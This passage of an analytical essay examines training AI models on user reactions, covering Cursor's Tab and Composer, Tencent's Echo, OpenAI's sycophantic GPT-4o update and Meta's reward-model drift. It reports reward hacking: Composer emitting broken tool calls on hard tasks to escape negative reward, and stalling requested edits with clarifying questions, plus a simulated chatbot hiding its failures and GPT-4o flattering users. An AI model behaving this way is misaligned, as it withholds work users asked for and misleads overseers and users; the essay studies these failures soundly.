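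The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If both figures are relative changes and the two models received similar requests, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and still accept about 25, while the number they didn't accept would fall from 75 to 54. Removing only suggestions that users would not have accepted, until the total fell by 21%, would by itself raise the accept rate by 27%. Most of the gain could therefore come from holding back bad suggestions rather than writing better ones, which is still useful and was Cursor's goal.

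The reward counts every suggestion that a user doesn't accept as a rejection, but a developer may keep typing before she has looked at the suggestion, or she may read it, take the idea and write her own version. If developers find a suggestion useful with probability r and accept useful ones at rate t, the model shows it only when r · t is above 0.25. For one-word completions with t = 0.9, r has to be above 28%. For a twenty-line block with t = 0.4, r has to be above 62.5%, so the model would hold back some long suggestions that most developers would find useful.

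This matters less for Tab than for a chatbot. Cursor wants to avoid interrupting people, and an ignored suggestion interrupts the user whatever she thought of it. The accept rate therefore measures Cursor's goal better than hearts measure the quality of a conversation.

### Learning from what developers write instead

A developer who ignores a suggestion usually writes her own code, which shows what she wanted. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used this code to train a code-completion model at Tencent. For example, if the model suggests `price * quantity` and the developer types `price * quantity * (1 + tax)`, a log of acceptances has only a blank for that suggestion, but her file contains the code the model should have suggested.

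When the model makes a suggestion, their system records the code just before and just after the cursor. It then tracks the code between those two pieces as the developer works. When she moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the system treats whatever is now between them as the code she wanted. This is often much longer than one suggestion should be, so a language model cuts it down to the part she needed when the suggestion was made. After further checks, they train the completion model to produce that part.

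The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The model trained on finished code, not on acceptances, so this rate is a partly independent check, unlike Cursor's. But the language model that trimmed the examples was instructed to keep them short enough to verify in seconds. Short suggestions are easier to accept, so some of the gain may come from a higher t.

Dong and colleagues argue that the finished code is reliable because professional users are responsible for the result. This is plausible for code that a developer wrote herself, but less so for a suggestion that she accepted without reading closely. If the suggestion was wrong, the system would record it as what she intended and train the model on its own mistake. The system also treats the code as finished when she moves on, so a bug that she fixes the next day would still count as her answer.

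Measuring how much accepted text users keep addresses part of this problem. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new Copilot model produced 20% more "accepted and retained characters" and had a 12% higher acceptance rate. But the new model also generated text three times as fast. A suggestion that arrives sooner is more likely to appear before the developer has typed past it, so some of the increase could come from developers seeing more suggestions.

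### Cursor Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code in response to requests. Developers usually train such agents on simulated tasks. In the March 2026 post *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on the reactions of real users.

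In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the units of text a language model processes) from people working with the current version. It converts their reactions into rewards, updates the model and runs tests to catch serious declines. If the results are good, it releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the version that Cursor is updating. Jackson and colleagues add that the reward is noisy and that training still needs large batches.

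Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with randomised groups of users. Edits by the agent were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delay fell by 10.3%. The post doesn't give margins of error or the number of users, so it is hard to tell how reliable the two smaller changes are. Faster responses may also account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

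Doing nothing counts as a rejection in Tab's reward, because a suggestion disappears unless the user accepts it, but as approval in Composer's measure of lasting edits, because an edit stays unless someone removes it. Each choice makes sense for its product, but Composer's measure has its own errors, because an edit with a bug also stays if nobody notices the bug. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour, which is too soon for many bugs to appear.

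### When the model controls which data go missing

Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples could never earn a negative reward.

Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but ordinary training can produce them without any intention. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1. On a hard task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt earns −0.6 on average, so training makes real attempts less probable. The probabilities of all the model's possible actions must add up to 1, so actions that training doesn't penalise become more probable. Broken calls weren't penalised because Cursor had removed them from the data. On an easy task, real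 attempts earn a positive reward on average, so they become more probable and broken calls become less probable. The habit therefore develops only on hard tasks.

A log filtered this way also makes the model look better as it gets worse. A model that completes 90% of 60 easy tasks and 20% of 40 hard ones has a success rate of 62%. If it breaks its tool calls on every hard task, its true success rate falls to 54%, but the log keeps only the easy tasks and shows 90%.

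In earlier sections, reactions were missing because users stayed silent or never saw the output. Here the model's own behaviour determines which outcomes enter the log, and training rewards it for keeping failures out. Dividing by the probability that an outcome enters the log can't correct this once that probability reaches zero for hard tasks. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures. In the example, a broken call would then earn −1, worse than the −0.6 for trying.

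Discarding long attempts may create a similar problem. Some developers drop any attempt that runs past a length limit, which also protects it from a bad score. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites one study in which dropping these attempts made outputs grow too quickly, although other studies found some benefit. Cursor kept the overlong attempts when training Composer 2.

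Composer's other failure was that it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so a response with no edits could not lose reward for bad code. The share of responses with an edit fell sharply.

The arithmetic is the same as for Tab. Suppose an edit that the user keeps earns 1, one that she removes earns −1, and a question earns 0. The model does best by editing only when the edit has at least a 50% chance of being kept. Tab's reward was designed to make the model show nothing below the threshold. A Composer user, however, has asked for an edit, and the model can ask a second or third question without lowering its reward. If each question earned −0.4, the threshold for editing would fall to 30%. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits through its own monitoring and changed the reward function, though the post doesn't explain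 how.

Meta's thumbs-up classifiers were biased against clarifying questions, while Cursor's rewards encouraged them. A question earned nothing in either system, but Meta's model could earn a thumbs up by answering, and Cursor's model could lose reward by making an edit.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on a live product gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats scores higher. Real users complain when their work goes wrong, so each attempt at reward hacking in effect produces a bug report.

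This argument is reasonable for failures that users can see and dislike, such as an agent that keeps breaking its tool calls. But it depends on the reward capturing what users want, and reward hacking is a problem because the reward often doesn't. Cursor's examples give the argument only limited support, because the company's monitoring caught the excess of questions and the post doesn't credit users with exposing the broken calls.

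Monitoring also works in simulations, where a team can notice problems without complaints from users. The main training of Composer 2 took place in simulated coding sessions. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the team watched for odd habits and sometimes added rewards to correct them. At one point the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it used only the terminal.

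Users also can't report a problem they don't notice, such as a security hole in code that runs. In the simulated booking conversations, the chatbot hid its failures so well that most users would have had no reason to complain. A third kind of hack is even harder for users to expose because they enjoy it.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed ChatGPT's system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

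OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

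A small shift in weights could have a large effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 0.3 lower on the thumbs reward. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer scores higher overall once w passes 0.4. The thumbs reward may seem harmless just below that point, but with a slightly higher weight the chatbot starts to favour flattery wherever the scores have this pattern.

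Before the update's release, most offline tests looked good, but OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the chatbot was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, but OpenAI gave more weight to the usage figures.

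The two accounts differ on the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI is more cautious. The update also changed how the model handled memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI thinks the changes may have combined to make the model more sycophantic, and that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases. The thumbs reward probably contributed. To measure how much, OpenAI would have to train the same model again without it, and it has published no such comparison.

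The log in this case recorded both positive and negative reactions, so better methods for interpreting missing reactions would not have solved the main problem. A thumbs down can discourage flattery only if users dislike the flattery when they rate the answer.

The A/B results also suggest that the update did more than make satisfied people more likely to press a button. Testers preferred the answers and came back more often, so r, their liking at the time, probably rose as well. This counts against the idea that a longer-term measure would have caught the problem. OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but the daily return rate is already a longer-term measure than a thumb rating, and it was higher for the flattering version.

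The public objected within two days, perhaps because flattery that pleases someone at first becomes irritating with repetition. The people who complained may also have differed from those in the test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users, and people who complain publicly are a self-selected group, as are people who leave hearts. The episode gives Cursor's argument some support because users did expose the problem, but they did so by posting examples online after the release. The reactions OpenAI had collected beforehand had been favorable.

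Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test with 100,000 users, that would be about 70 people, too few to noticeably change an average rating even if all of them had a bad experience. Some of them might also have rated the flattering answers highly, as the gullible minority did in the simulations.

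OpenAI has since said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to listen more to its expert testers. These changes let OpenAI block a release on human judgement even if users react well to it, and doing so would have stopped the April update. But OpenAI is still under commercial pressure to follow users' reactions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some users found GPT-5 colder than its predecessor. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

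### Meta's later evidence on fresh data and warning signs

Meta's work on character chatbots also provides some evidence for frequent retraining. Nie and colleagues trained two versions of the same starting model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest released chatbot and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier ones. In a randomised test, the version trained on newer prompts raised engagement among active users by 10.6% compared with the other. This supports Cursor's case for fresh data, although the test measured engagement and not whether people liked the answers more.

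Their reward models also became outdated quickly. One trained on annotators' comparisons up to September 2024 picked the preferred answer 72.5% of the time on that month's batch, but only 57.2% of the time on October's. For comparisons that annotators made while chatting with the model, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is no better than guessing. Adding October's data to the training set raised both October accuracies, to 72.1% and 64.4%. A company that keeps optimising against last month's reward model may therefore be using scores that are close to random. These models learned from paid annotators, but a model trained on hearts would also have to score answers unlike those in its log.

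The failed version 12 showed two warning signs before its release. On users' prompts, the reward model scored its answers above the previous version's unusually often. On conversations from Meta's internal testing, it did so only 43.7% of the time, so by that measure the new version was worse. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two figures as a sign that training has gone too far. The check takes little effort, but it works only when the two sources have different weaknesses. If the internal testers had liked the same excesses as the users, both figures would have risen.
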